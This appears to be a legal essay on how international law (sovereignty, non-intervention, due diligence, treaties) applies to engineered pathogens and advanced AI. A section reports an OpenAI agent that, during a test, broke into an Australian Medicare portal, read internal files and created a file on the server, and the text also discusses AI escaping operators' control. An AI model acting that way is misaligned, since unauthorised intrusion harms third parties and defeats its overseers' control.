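# International governance of catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens and advanced AI

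## The two risks and the rules between states

International governance of catastrophic risk is the set of laws, institutions and agreements through which states try to prevent disasters that could kill people on every continent. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI make this problem acute. An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism or virus that someone has deliberately altered or built in a laboratory. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their successors. Both are dual use, meaning the same knowledge and equipment can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Both can also do harm far from the country where the work takes place, while a government's authority mostly stops at its border.

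Suppose officials in state A have good evidence that a laboratory in state B is altering a virus in a way that could start a pandemic worse than any on record. They tell B's government, which replies that the work is legal, useful and none of A's business, and lets it continue. The same problem arises if a company in B is training an AI system that A's experts believe nobody will be able to control. In both cases, B has attacked no one and probably does not mean to. A may lawfully do quite a lot in response, but nothing that would reliably stop the work.

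### What makes a risk globally catastrophic

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of sudden, extraordinary harm on a world scale that governments cannot contain. This wording follows a definition for biology by Monica Schoch-Spana and twelve colleagues, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017). In their definition, biological agents cause a disaster so sudden and widespread that controlling it is "beyond the collective capability of national and international governments", even with the help of private companies. The agent may emerge naturally, be deliberately created and released, or escape from the laboratory that engineered it.

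Other definitions are based on the number of deaths. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold at a plausible loss of 10% or more of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) loosely uses 100 million deaths. COVID-19 caused around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate, which is well below both thresholds. It may still meet the Schoch-Spana definition, since for long stretches governments did not control it.

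That vagueness is a drawback, but the definition by loss of control is more useful for governance because it ties the size of the risk to what governments are able to do. A pathogen that would overwhelm an unprepared world might not overwhelm a prepared one. The definition also applies to AI without changes. A death count can be checked afterwards, but neither definition helps much beforehand. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, remarked when the Center published its definition that even an event that ends up killing 100 million people may well not look like such an event at the start.

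### Where the danger could come from

A government may run the dangerous programme itself. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, treat state biological weapons programmes as a catastrophic risk in their own right and look for ways to change states' intentions. A state can pay for years of work and keep it secret, and it may have powerful allies to shield it if another state finds out.

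Private attackers, whether terrorist groups or single trained people, have no such protection. Almost any government would arrest them if it knew about them, but they are hard to detect. Sayapin points out in *International Law for a Fragile World*, a legal essay from April 2026, that scientists can now reconstruct viruses from published genetic sequences, which spreads this ability beyond laboratories that states control. The two technologies are also connected here, because an AI system might give an attacker uplift, meaning an increase in a person's ability to do something harmful.

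Laboratory accidents, as well as deliberate attacks, can expose people to dangerous pathogens. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* catalogues known incidents and lists laboratory accidents separately from biological weapons events. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* cites the virus behind COVID-19 as an example. A joint study by the World Health Organization and China in early 2021 judged a laboratory incident extremely unlikely, but many scientists and officials were left with more questions than before. The same article warns that investigators may never establish the origin of some outbreaks.

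The last source is specific to AI. A system might escape its operators' control, acting against their instructions when they can no longer correct it or shut it down. An escaped virus spreads and mutates, but a sufficiently capable AI system could also choose its next step in response to what the authorities have just done. There may then be no person whose decision the law can treat as the cause of the harm. This fits Sayapin's general worry that autonomous systems weaken the link between a human decision, control over the operation and legal responsibility for the result.

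State A will often be unable to tell which of these it faces. A covert weapons programme and a badly run vaccine project can look the same from outside, and State B's government may not know what one of its companies has built.

### What state A may do

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory and its legal independence from other states. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter, a 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined, bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. Neither A nor B therefore has legal authority over the other, so A cannot order B to close the laboratory, even if A is much larger and has better virologists.

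So A starts with diplomacy. Article 33 obliges the parties to a dispute that could endanger peace to try negotiation, enquiry, mediation, arbitration, a court or another peaceful means of their choice. Under Article 35, A may bring the matter to the Security Council, the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for peace and security, or to the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. The Council may investigate, and the Assembly may debate the matter and make recommendations, but the Assembly's recommendations do not oblige B to let anyone into the building.

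If A wants to press harder, it is constrained by the rule of non-intervention, under which a state may not coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide freely. Article 2(7) of the Charter is often cited here, but it bars the United Nations itself, rather than individual states, from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Between states, non-intervention is customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. The leading statement of the rule is a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. In the early 1980s the United States had trained, armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters. It stayed away from the hearing on the merits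 and lost. The summary of the Court's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* records votes of twelve to three that the United States had unlawfully intervened and, by the same margin, that it had unlawfully used force.

The test in the judgment has two parts, and an intervention is unlawful only if it meets both:

- it bears on a matter that sovereignty leaves each state free to decide, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy;
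- it uses coercion, which the judges called the very essence of prohibited intervention.

The first question is whether B is free to decide what its laboratories and data centres do. The judgment largely favours B here. When the United States complained that Nicaragua was building up an excessive military, the Court replied that international law has no rules limiting a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". If a state may arm as it likes until it promises not to, A will struggle to show that B is less free to run a research laboratory. But the Court added that domestic policy belongs to a state alone only so long as it violates no international obligation, and that a state can use its sovereignty to accept limits on its sovereignty. B's freedom therefore shrinks with each obligation it takes on. Even without a new treaty, B may already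 be bound by due diligence, a state's legal duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states. How far that duty applies to the work of a laboratory is disputed.

The judgment is more permissive about coercion. The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and finally imposed a full trade embargo, and the Court did not consider these measures a breach of the non-intervention rule. A may therefore cut off aid and trade unless it has promised not to. The United States had made such a promise, and the Court found that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship and commerce the two countries had signed in 1956. If B has broken an obligation owed to A, A may also take proportionate countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but are lawful as a response, as long as they involve no force.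 This right belongs to the injured state and does not extend to its allies, at least on the Court's reasoning about the United States and El Salvador.

The judges did not settle where pressure becomes coercion. They defined only the parts of the rule needed to decide the dispute, and those parts concerned armed rebels. They therefore left open whether a cyber operation that quietly disables B's data centre counts as coercion. Sayapin notes wide agreement that sovereignty and non-intervention apply in cyberspace, but much less on how they apply.

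A might want only to look inside, but entering without consent is illegal too. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, a state claimed a right to intervene in another state's territory to secure evidence for an international tribunal. The Court rejected this, partly because such a right would in practice belong to the most powerful states. Unauthorised flights over a country also violate its sovereignty, and in the Nicaragua case the Court applied this to high-altitude reconnaissance flights. These rules matter for both technologies because A's whole complaint may rest on facts that only an inspection could confirm.

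Article 2(4) of the Charter bars the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, so A could not lawfully bomb the laboratory unless an exception applied. The Charter has two main exceptions. One is self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The Court understood an armed attack to include regular forces crossing a border and armed bands that a state sends to fight on a comparable scale, but not supplying weapons to rebels. Reckless research is even further from that description. If A believes that a release is days away, it will want to strike first. The Court did not decide whether a state may do so, because Nicaragua and the United States had argued only about attacks that had already happened, and lawyers still disagree about anticipatory self-defence.

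The other way is through the Security Council, whose Chapter VII powers to bind all states and authorise sanctions or force do not depend on an armed attack. The Council need only determine that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39). It may then order members to break off trade and communications with B (Article 41) and, if that is inadequate, take military action (Article 42). Members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions (Article 25), and the protection of domestic jurisdiction in Article 2(7) does not prevent enforcement under Chapter VII.

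The Security Council can therefore lawfully close B's laboratory against B's will, but this needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but Article 27(3) imposes no such duty under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. This matters a great deal for advanced AI because most of the companies that train the most capable systems are in the United States and China. Going to court does not get A past the veto either, because if A wins a judgment and B refuses to comply, A may turn to the Security Council under Article 94.

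### Treaties and consent

If the general rules leave B so much freedom, A can ask B to give some of it up by treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how treaties work, includes free consent and good faith among its principles. Under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to them, so B can decline to sign. Under Article 54 a party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent, so B can often sign and later leave.

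The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no end date, but parties can withdraw. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists a right to withdraw if a party "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its country's supreme interests. The word "decides" leaves that judgment to the withdrawing state. According to the English text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), East Germany's law gazette, the state need only notify the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance and explain the events behind its decision.

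A state that never joined a treaty may still be bound by the same rule as custom. Rhodes and Kemp give the example of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, whose ban on using biological and chemical agents in war has passed into customary law and applies to every state. B would still be bound by that ban if it left the BWC. But the custom they describe concerns use in war, not peacetime laboratory work like B's. AI was even less regulated when Rhodes and Kemp mapped the field in 2019, and they found that international law did not directly govern the development of AI with high, human-like ability.

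Sayapin attacks the principle itself. His clearest example is the gene drive, a genetic change that scientists design to spread quickly through a wild population, such as mosquitoes. One government may authorise a release without asking anyone else, and the change may then alter ecosystems across a whole region for generations. He concludes that some kinds of technological intervention need collective constraint that does not depend on each state's agreement. This criticism is strong because consent is supposed to protect states from decisions they had no part in, yet in the case of A and B it protects B's decision while A's population bears much of the risk. The argument does not settle who would decide instead, and the Court's 1949 remark about powerful states also applies to that question.

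His other complaint, that the law depends on tracing harm to an identifiable actor, is weaker in the case of A and B, because the site and the government responsible for it are known. Attribution becomes a serious obstacle when investigators have to start from an outbreak or a system failure and search for its source.

### How the two technologies differ

The same general rules on sovereignty, intervention, force and consent apply to viruses and AI systems, though separate treaties also cover biological weapons. The things the law would have to control differ much more than these rules do.

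| | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Materials needed | Small amounts of biological material, and equipment with many lawful uses | To train a leading system, many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity; to run a finished one, far less |
| Size and visibility of facilities | Possibly one ordinary laboratory among many, with little to see from outside | Very large buildings with heavy power use for training; a finished model fits on ordinary storage |
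| Number of capable actors | Disputed: many people have relevant training, and far fewer could complete a dangerous project | A small number of companies for leading systems; very many users once someone publishes a model |
| Speed of spread | Days to months, with travellers | Minutes to hours, over networks |
| Can the harm be recalled? | No, though vaccines, treatment and isolation can slow or end an outbreak | An operator can switch off a system on its own machines; nobody can recall copies that others hold |

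Before a release, AI looks easier to govern than engineered pathogens. Training a leading system takes a big site and scarce parts, which foreign governments can count and watch, while a pathogen project may never grow beyond a few rooms. After a release, this advantage mostly disappears, because a copied model spreads faster than any disease and causes no symptoms that would reveal where it has gone. The advantage before release may also be temporary. If developers learn to reach the same ability with fewer chips, foreign governments will no longer be able to pick out the data centres by satellite.

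One advantage in dealing with biological risks is that health services have long fought epidemics and know roughly what to do, even when they act late. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI system that has spread beyond its operators' control.

### Four tasks, seven views

A security regime consists of the rules, monitoring, enforcement and emergency arrangements that together keep a danger under control. A proposal for one is incomplete if it omits any of these four parts.

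International governance must set a rule clear enough that a laboratory director or a company's engineers can tell whether they are breaking it. Dual use makes this harder, because a forbidden project and a permitted one can share most of their steps. Governance must also detect breaches, which between states means one state learning what happens inside a building that another controls. It must stop a state or group that refuses to comply, including a state that has a veto or an ally with one. If the other measures fail, it must limit the harm, which for pathogens takes more than medicine. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), an article on how regions would fare in a global catastrophe, describes a severe pandemic in which essential workers fall ill or die, supply chains break down and famine follows. The total toll could far exceed the deaths from the disease itself.

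Seven views compete over how to do this, and they disagree about which of the four tasks is the hard one.

1. Existing international law already obliges states to prevent such harm, and the work that remains is to spell out that duty and hold states to it.
2. National governments should keep control, because only they have the laws, the police and the public accountability to regulate what happens on their territory.
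3. States should strengthen the biological treaties, above all the BWC, so that parties can check one another's compliance.
4. A new treaty should halt the development of advanced AI, at least until its developers can show that they are able to control it.
5. Other states should compel a state that will not stop catastrophic work, through sanctions first and in the last resort by force.
6. The world needs a global authority with power over these technologies, since no arrangement that depends on each state's consent can bind the one that refuses.
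7. Controls on the supply of critical materials, together with defences that work whoever the attacker is, will protect more people than treaties can.

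## The view that existing law already requires prevention

Lawyers who hold this view base it on sovereignty, the same principle that protects State B. States are equal, so B's right to run its laboratory has to be compatible with A's right not to be harmed by it. In 1928 Max Huber, a Swiss judge deciding which of two states owned the island of Palmas, wrote that a state with exclusive authority over a territory also has a duty to protect other states' rights there. By that reasoning, B must police the laboratory if no other state may. B would already owe this duty under customary law, so A would not need B to sign a new treaty. Lawyers would still have to work out what the duty means for a virus laboratory or a data centre.

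### How courts built the no-harm rule

The no-harm rule forbids a state from letting activities on its territory cause serious damage in another. It goes back to a dispute over a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that injures another country by fumes, if the injury is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. It ordered Canada to pay for past damage and set operating rules for the smelter, with emission limits that varied with the weather. The tribunal did not ask how careful Canada had been, so the Trail Smelter decision sets a threshold of harm and proof but no real standard of care.

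The International Court of Justice added a test of knowledge in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the Court still held Albania responsible, because nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing, and Albania had warned no one. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. But because a victim cannot investigate on another state's soil, the Court let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence.

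Pulp Mills (2010) gave the fullest account of what a careful state does. Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on the river the two countries share. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform the joint river commission and notify Argentina before approving the work. It also found that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution, and the one mill that had opened stayed open. Under the judgment, a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. It must adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance against both public and private operators. It must also assess the likely impact of an industrial project that could do serious harm across a border before the project begins, although the Court left the content of that assessment to each state's own law.

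Due diligence is therefore a duty of conduct. A state that took proper care has kept its obligation even if an accident follows.

The latest step is the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The Court held that the no-harm duty applies to climate change, rejecting several states' argument that the problem was too cumulative and global. A risk of significant harm is enough to trigger the duty, so a state may not wait for the damage, according to the law firm Withers' summary, *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*. The Court called the required level of care stringent, and according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, it includes adopting rules and measures that reduce the risk. States owe the duty to the international community as a whole, according to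 another law firm's note, Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. Even a distant country could then demand that a state comply, without first showing special injury to itself.

The advisory opinion is not binding, and it concerned the environment. The 2001 articles on hazardous activities by the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, fit State B's laboratory more closely. They expressly cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. Under them, states should authorise such activities in advance, assess the risk and notify the countries that might be harmed. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, and they apply only to harm through physical consequences. That clearly includes harm from an escaped virus, but it may not include damage an AI system does over a network.

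### Precaution, and a duty to regulate AI

These cases depend on someone being able to say roughly what the risk is. The precautionary principle applies to serious threats about which scientists are still unsure. In its best-known wording, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

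Grant Wilson shows in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* that how much this requires depends on a treaty's wording. The UN climate convention provides only that its parties should not cite uncertainty as a reason for delay. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets members restrict trade, as an exception, when the evidence is incomplete. The convention on trade in endangered species goes further and obliges its parties to act in the best interest of the species when in doubt. Only wording like this would require B to do anything about its laboratory.

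Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have an obligation of this stronger kind towards advanced AI. Their argument combines precaution with human rights law:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but most accept that the risk is above zero, and nobody could undo the result.
2. Precaution was made for disagreements like this. It began in environmental law, but states have since applied it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and its founding declarations aimed to protect human life as well as nature.
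3. Precaution can require action as well as excuse it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated it as part of due diligence, which applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life binds every state, by treaty or by custom, and obliges it to protect people from threats it did not create. The source may be a private company or even a natural disaster, and the victims may live abroad.
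5. The threat need not be certain or close. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can fail in this duty even if nobody dies.
6. States must therefore keep assessing the risks of AI and must pass laws on licensing, security and supervision.

The second step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues cite a WTO panel that in 2006 knew of no authoritative ruling that precaution is a general or customary rule, and a 1998 ruling that left open its status outside environmental law. But they may not need this step. If due diligence already covers plausible but unproven risks, as the law of the sea chamber held, a state that ignores such a risk breaks a much better established rule. They also suggest that developers should have to prove an AI system safe before selling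 it, but concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden on the basis of precaution.

The human rights cases also do not show that existing law already requires prevention. The European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" where a state allegedly failed to protect a particular person, but it has demanded more of states over dangerous activities such as waste sites. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas, the Human Rights Committee was willing to consider dangers ten to fifteen years away. But it found no breach of the right to life, partly because that period left time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that there is still time to protect people from superintelligence,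 meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because its tribunals can already hear complaints. This advantage is smallest for the United States and China, where it would matter most. The United States has ratified the covenant but not the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Committee, and China has signed the covenant without ratifying it.

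Others object that regulation would sacrifice some of AI's benefits. McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that these benefits are substantial and certain while experts do not agree that the existential risk is real, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This answers the case for doing nothing, but it does not establish how much regulators should do, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work. Their argument supports a duty to license and supervise AI developers much better than it supports a duty to halt them.

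### Why Wilson and Sayapin want more

Wilson argued earlier for a treaty, after scientists altered a bird flu virus in 2011 so that it spread among ferrets. He agrees that some binding duties exist. The Convention on Biological Diversity requires its parties to regulate, manage or control the risks of modified organisms, and he reads this as covering laboratory work. But the convention names no specific measures, such as safety standards or staff training, and has no means of enforcement. The Cartagena Protocol, its supplement on biosafety, mostly concerns organisms that cross borders in trade and lets each government decide which risks are acceptable. Article 17 of the protocol requires a government to notify affected countries if an organism escapes abroad by accident, which is useful but happens only after the escape. The United States belongs to neither treaty. Wilson finds a similar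 gap in the BWC, which permits dangerous research with a peaceful purpose.

Wilson's proposed treaty would cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together. A body of experts would decide when a technology gives reasonable grounds for concern, and could then require permits, set laboratory rules or ban the work until its proponents had answered the concern. States could override the experts by majority vote. Wilson would also let a majority, or two thirds, of the parties change the treaty for all of them, a sharp departure from the rule that a state is bound only by what it accepts. He also wants either national "science courts" or an international court open to citizens. Many states would refuse all this, but the proposal does specify who decides what reasonable care is, which the general duty leaves open.

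Sayapin thinks there is a more basic problem than missing detail, which is that technological harm often comes from many systems interacting. His example is the flash crash, in which trading algorithms disrupt financial markets within minutes without anyone intending it. Lawyers can name the firms involved, but they cannot trace the damage to a single decision. He would therefore make due diligence a continuous duty to look for risks and reduce them. This would include compulsory risk assessments before high-impact AI is used, legally binding biosafety rules for advanced genetic research, and resilience standards for critical digital infrastructure. A state's responsibility would then depend on whether it had adequate safeguards in place before the harm occurred.

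This view is more a proposal than a description of current law, but courts and tribunals have already held states responsible for failing to prevent harm from their territory. After the Trail Smelter arbitration, Canada paid for damage from a privately owned smelter, and after the Corfu Channel case, Albania paid for damage from mines that it may not have laid. When a state is accused of failing to supervise, it matters less that no human chose the harmful act.

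### The Australian health portal

An incident in June 2026 shows how these rules apply to AI. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, was researching medical spending for an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September, and it used an inbox meant for tips from the public. The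 prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the access unauthorised but the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

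The agent did not coerce the Australian government, so Australia cannot rely on the non-intervention rule against the United States. If an American intelligence agency had entered the server, Australia could have alleged a violation of its sovereignty, although states disagree on whether an intrusion that does little damage counts as one. But OpenAI is a private company. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, a company's act counts as the state's only in a few situations, mainly when the company exercises governmental authority, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the act as its own. Courts apply these tests strictly. In the Nicaragua case the Court did not attribute the contras' own abuses to the United States, despite its support for them. No published account suggests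 that the US government ordered or directed OpenAI's test. The agent's disobedience does not affect attribution, because even a deliberate intrusion by OpenAI would have been a private act.

Australia would instead have to rely on due diligence and argue that the United States failed to supervise a company under its authority. The two governments do not agree that the duty exists in this form. Australia has said that a state that knows of wrongful cyber activity from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it if it can. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to show a general legal obligation of due diligence.

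Even if a court sided with Australia on that, Australia would have to prove that American officials knew or should have known of the danger, had the power to act and did not use it. It would also have to show significant harm. This claim would probably fail on the published facts. OpenAI itself took almost two months to record the breach, and Marles's description of the impact would not help Australia in court.

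The next such case could be harder for the United States to defend. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving agents that did things their users had not intended. Officials can no longer treat the danger as unforeseeable. If another agent caused serious damage abroad and the United States still had no rules for such tests, Australia's lawyers would have a much stronger argument.

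If Australia proved a breach, the United States would have to end any continuing violation and make reparation, and Australia could ask for assurances that the breach would not be repeated. Since there is little damage to pay for, reparation might amount to a formal apology from the United States, separate from the one OpenAI has already made on its own behalf.

In practice, Australia is relying on its own law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government taskforce will consider whether anyone committed a crime. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" would matter to any offence that requires intent. This is an example of Sayapin's problem of the missing decision. The Australian government also plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents,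 which OpenAI says it would welcome.

### A virus escapes from a laboratory

Suppose that the altered virus in State B infects a laboratory worker and starts an epidemic in State A. A's claim is stronger in this case because the harm is physical and clearly more than minor. A had also written to B about the laboratory, so B cannot say that it did not know. If B's officials discovered the infection and kept quiet, B would have failed to warn A, just as Albania failed to warn the British ships. B would also have broken the Cartagena Protocol's duty to notify, if it is a party.

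If a government ministry runs the laboratory, its conduct counts as B's own. If a private company runs it, A must again show that B supervised badly. In both cases a court would ask whether B assessed the risk before approving the work, inspected the laboratory, enforced its own safety rules and acted on A's letter. If B did all of this competently and the worker fell ill through bad luck, B may have met its duty and owe A nothing, regardless of how many people die.

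Causation would be the hardest part for A to prove. A would first have to connect the epidemic to this laboratory, but B has the samples, staff records and witnesses. The Corfu Channel judgment lets A argue from circumstantial evidence, but B's silence alone would not prove where the virus came from, and A could be left with the same doubts that surround the origin of COVID-19. A might then have to show that proper care would have prevented the escape. On this point, B would cite the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica. The court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide but awarded no compensation, because it was not certain enough that action by Serbia would have prevented it.

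### What the duty can do without a court

A state that accuses another of failing to prevent harm may find no court to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, whether in general, in a treaty or for the particular case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it, and China has none in force. The Trail Smelter arbitration could go ahead because Canada agreed to it. The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on AI or engineered pathogens without the consent of the states concerned, as it did on climate change, but those states could ignore the opinion.

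A court would also have trouble deciding which steps are reasonable. The Trail tribunal could rely on experts who had studied smelters and smoke for years. There is much less agreement on how well a developer must isolate an AI agent during a test, or what evidence should satisfy a regulator that the test is safe to start. Judges usually look at what careful states do, so they will find it hard to condemn one state for doing little if the others do little too. The standard can rise quickly once a few governments adopt serious rules, but the duty does not make any government adopt them first.

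Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention. The International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in 1949, but the two countries didn't settle the matter until the 1990s. In 2022 the Court awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for Uganda's part in a war that had killed an enormous number of people. The Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. No state could pay for a global catastrophe, and a government that expects to remain in office after one may not take damages into account.

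The lawyers' best reply is that these objections concern what happens after the harm, while the duty to prevent applies before it. Although under the Commission's articles on state responsibility a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens, the duties to assess, notify and supervise are separate, and a state can breach them even when nothing has gone wrong. Uruguay lost on this kind of point in Pulp Mills, even though Argentina could not prove pollution. State A can therefore demand a risk assessment and a serious answer from B today, as a legal right and without threatening anyone. If B has broken the law, A may also have grounds for countermeasures.

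National courts can enforce the duty against their own governments. In the Urgenda case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights, including the right to life, to uphold an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The ruling did not require another state's consent, and it came before the worst of the damage. A similar case about AI or pathogen research would depend on local law and on judges willing to hear it, so it would be easiest to bring where courts are already independent.

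The duty can also give treaty negotiators a starting point. The preamble to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer restated that states must not let activities under their control damage the environment of other states. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added a list of chemicals, with limits and dates for each. Customary law contains no such list for laboratories or AI developers, so states would still have to agree on one.

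## The view that national governments should keep control

Supporters of national control want each government to decide what counts as reasonable care in its own laboratories and data centres, through its own laws and inspectors. They can accept that the risks are global, but they argue that only national governments can do much about them, and that giving the job to anyone else would lose more than it gained.

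### Why authority might stay with states

Only a government can search a laboratory, seize a company's records and arrest its director. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks how states use nuclear material, enter a country with its agreement and have no police powers there. Local officials also notice things that foreigners would miss. In December 2022, a city code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse she thought was empty. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and thousands of vials, some labeled with the names of dangerous pathogens. No international inspector would have had any reason to visit Reedley. But the case also weakens the argument a little, since the United States has large public health and security agencies and still found the laboratory by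 luck.

Governments also answer to their own people. Research on altered viruses may lead to vaccines, and AI may bring large benefits, so somebody has to decide how much danger to accept. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, but not an international secretariat. This argument is stronger for France than for China, where voters cannot remove the government. Even in a democracy, it covers only some of the people at risk, because people in other countries would die in the same pandemic and have no vote there.

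If governments adopt different rules, they can learn from one another's mistakes. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the best-known version of this idea in 1932, when he described a single American state as a laboratory for social and economic experiments. He added the condition that the experiments take place "without risk to the rest of the country". Governments can meet that condition when they try out different deadlines for reporting accidents or different ways of licensing laboratories, but not when they disagree about whether to allow a dangerous experiment, because a mistake by one government could cause a pandemic that reaches the others.

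Strong states can use a supposed danger as a pretext for intervening, which gives weak states a further reason to hold on to non-intervention. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded the next month without a new Council resolution authorising it. American investigators later searched the country and found no evidence of the mobile laboratories. This argument is stronger for pathogens than for AI, because almost any country could host a suspicious laboratory, while most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which need little protection from such pretexts.

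### How the United States applies the view

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". President Trump repeated this position in November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (SI), his administration's name for AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that need watching.

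The United States has taken the same position on disease. In January 2025 Trump ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and the political influence of its members, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. It had to do so to avoid being bound by them, because amendments to the regulations apply to every party that does not object in time.

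Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained that the amendments were vaguely worded and threatened American sovereignty. The sovereignty complaint is hard to support because the Regulations define the WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice, so the organisation could not have ordered an American lockdown with or without the amendments. The amendments would, however, have added some duties, such as naming a national authority to carry out the rules.

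At home the government has been more willing to regulate biology than AI. In July 2026 it issued a policy on high-risk biological research, including gain-of-function work, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. According to the health department's summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must identify and assess the riskiest projects before the government pays for them. They consider the work's possible consequences instead of checking it against a short list of pathogens. This is an improvement because a list cannot include a virus that nobody has made yet.

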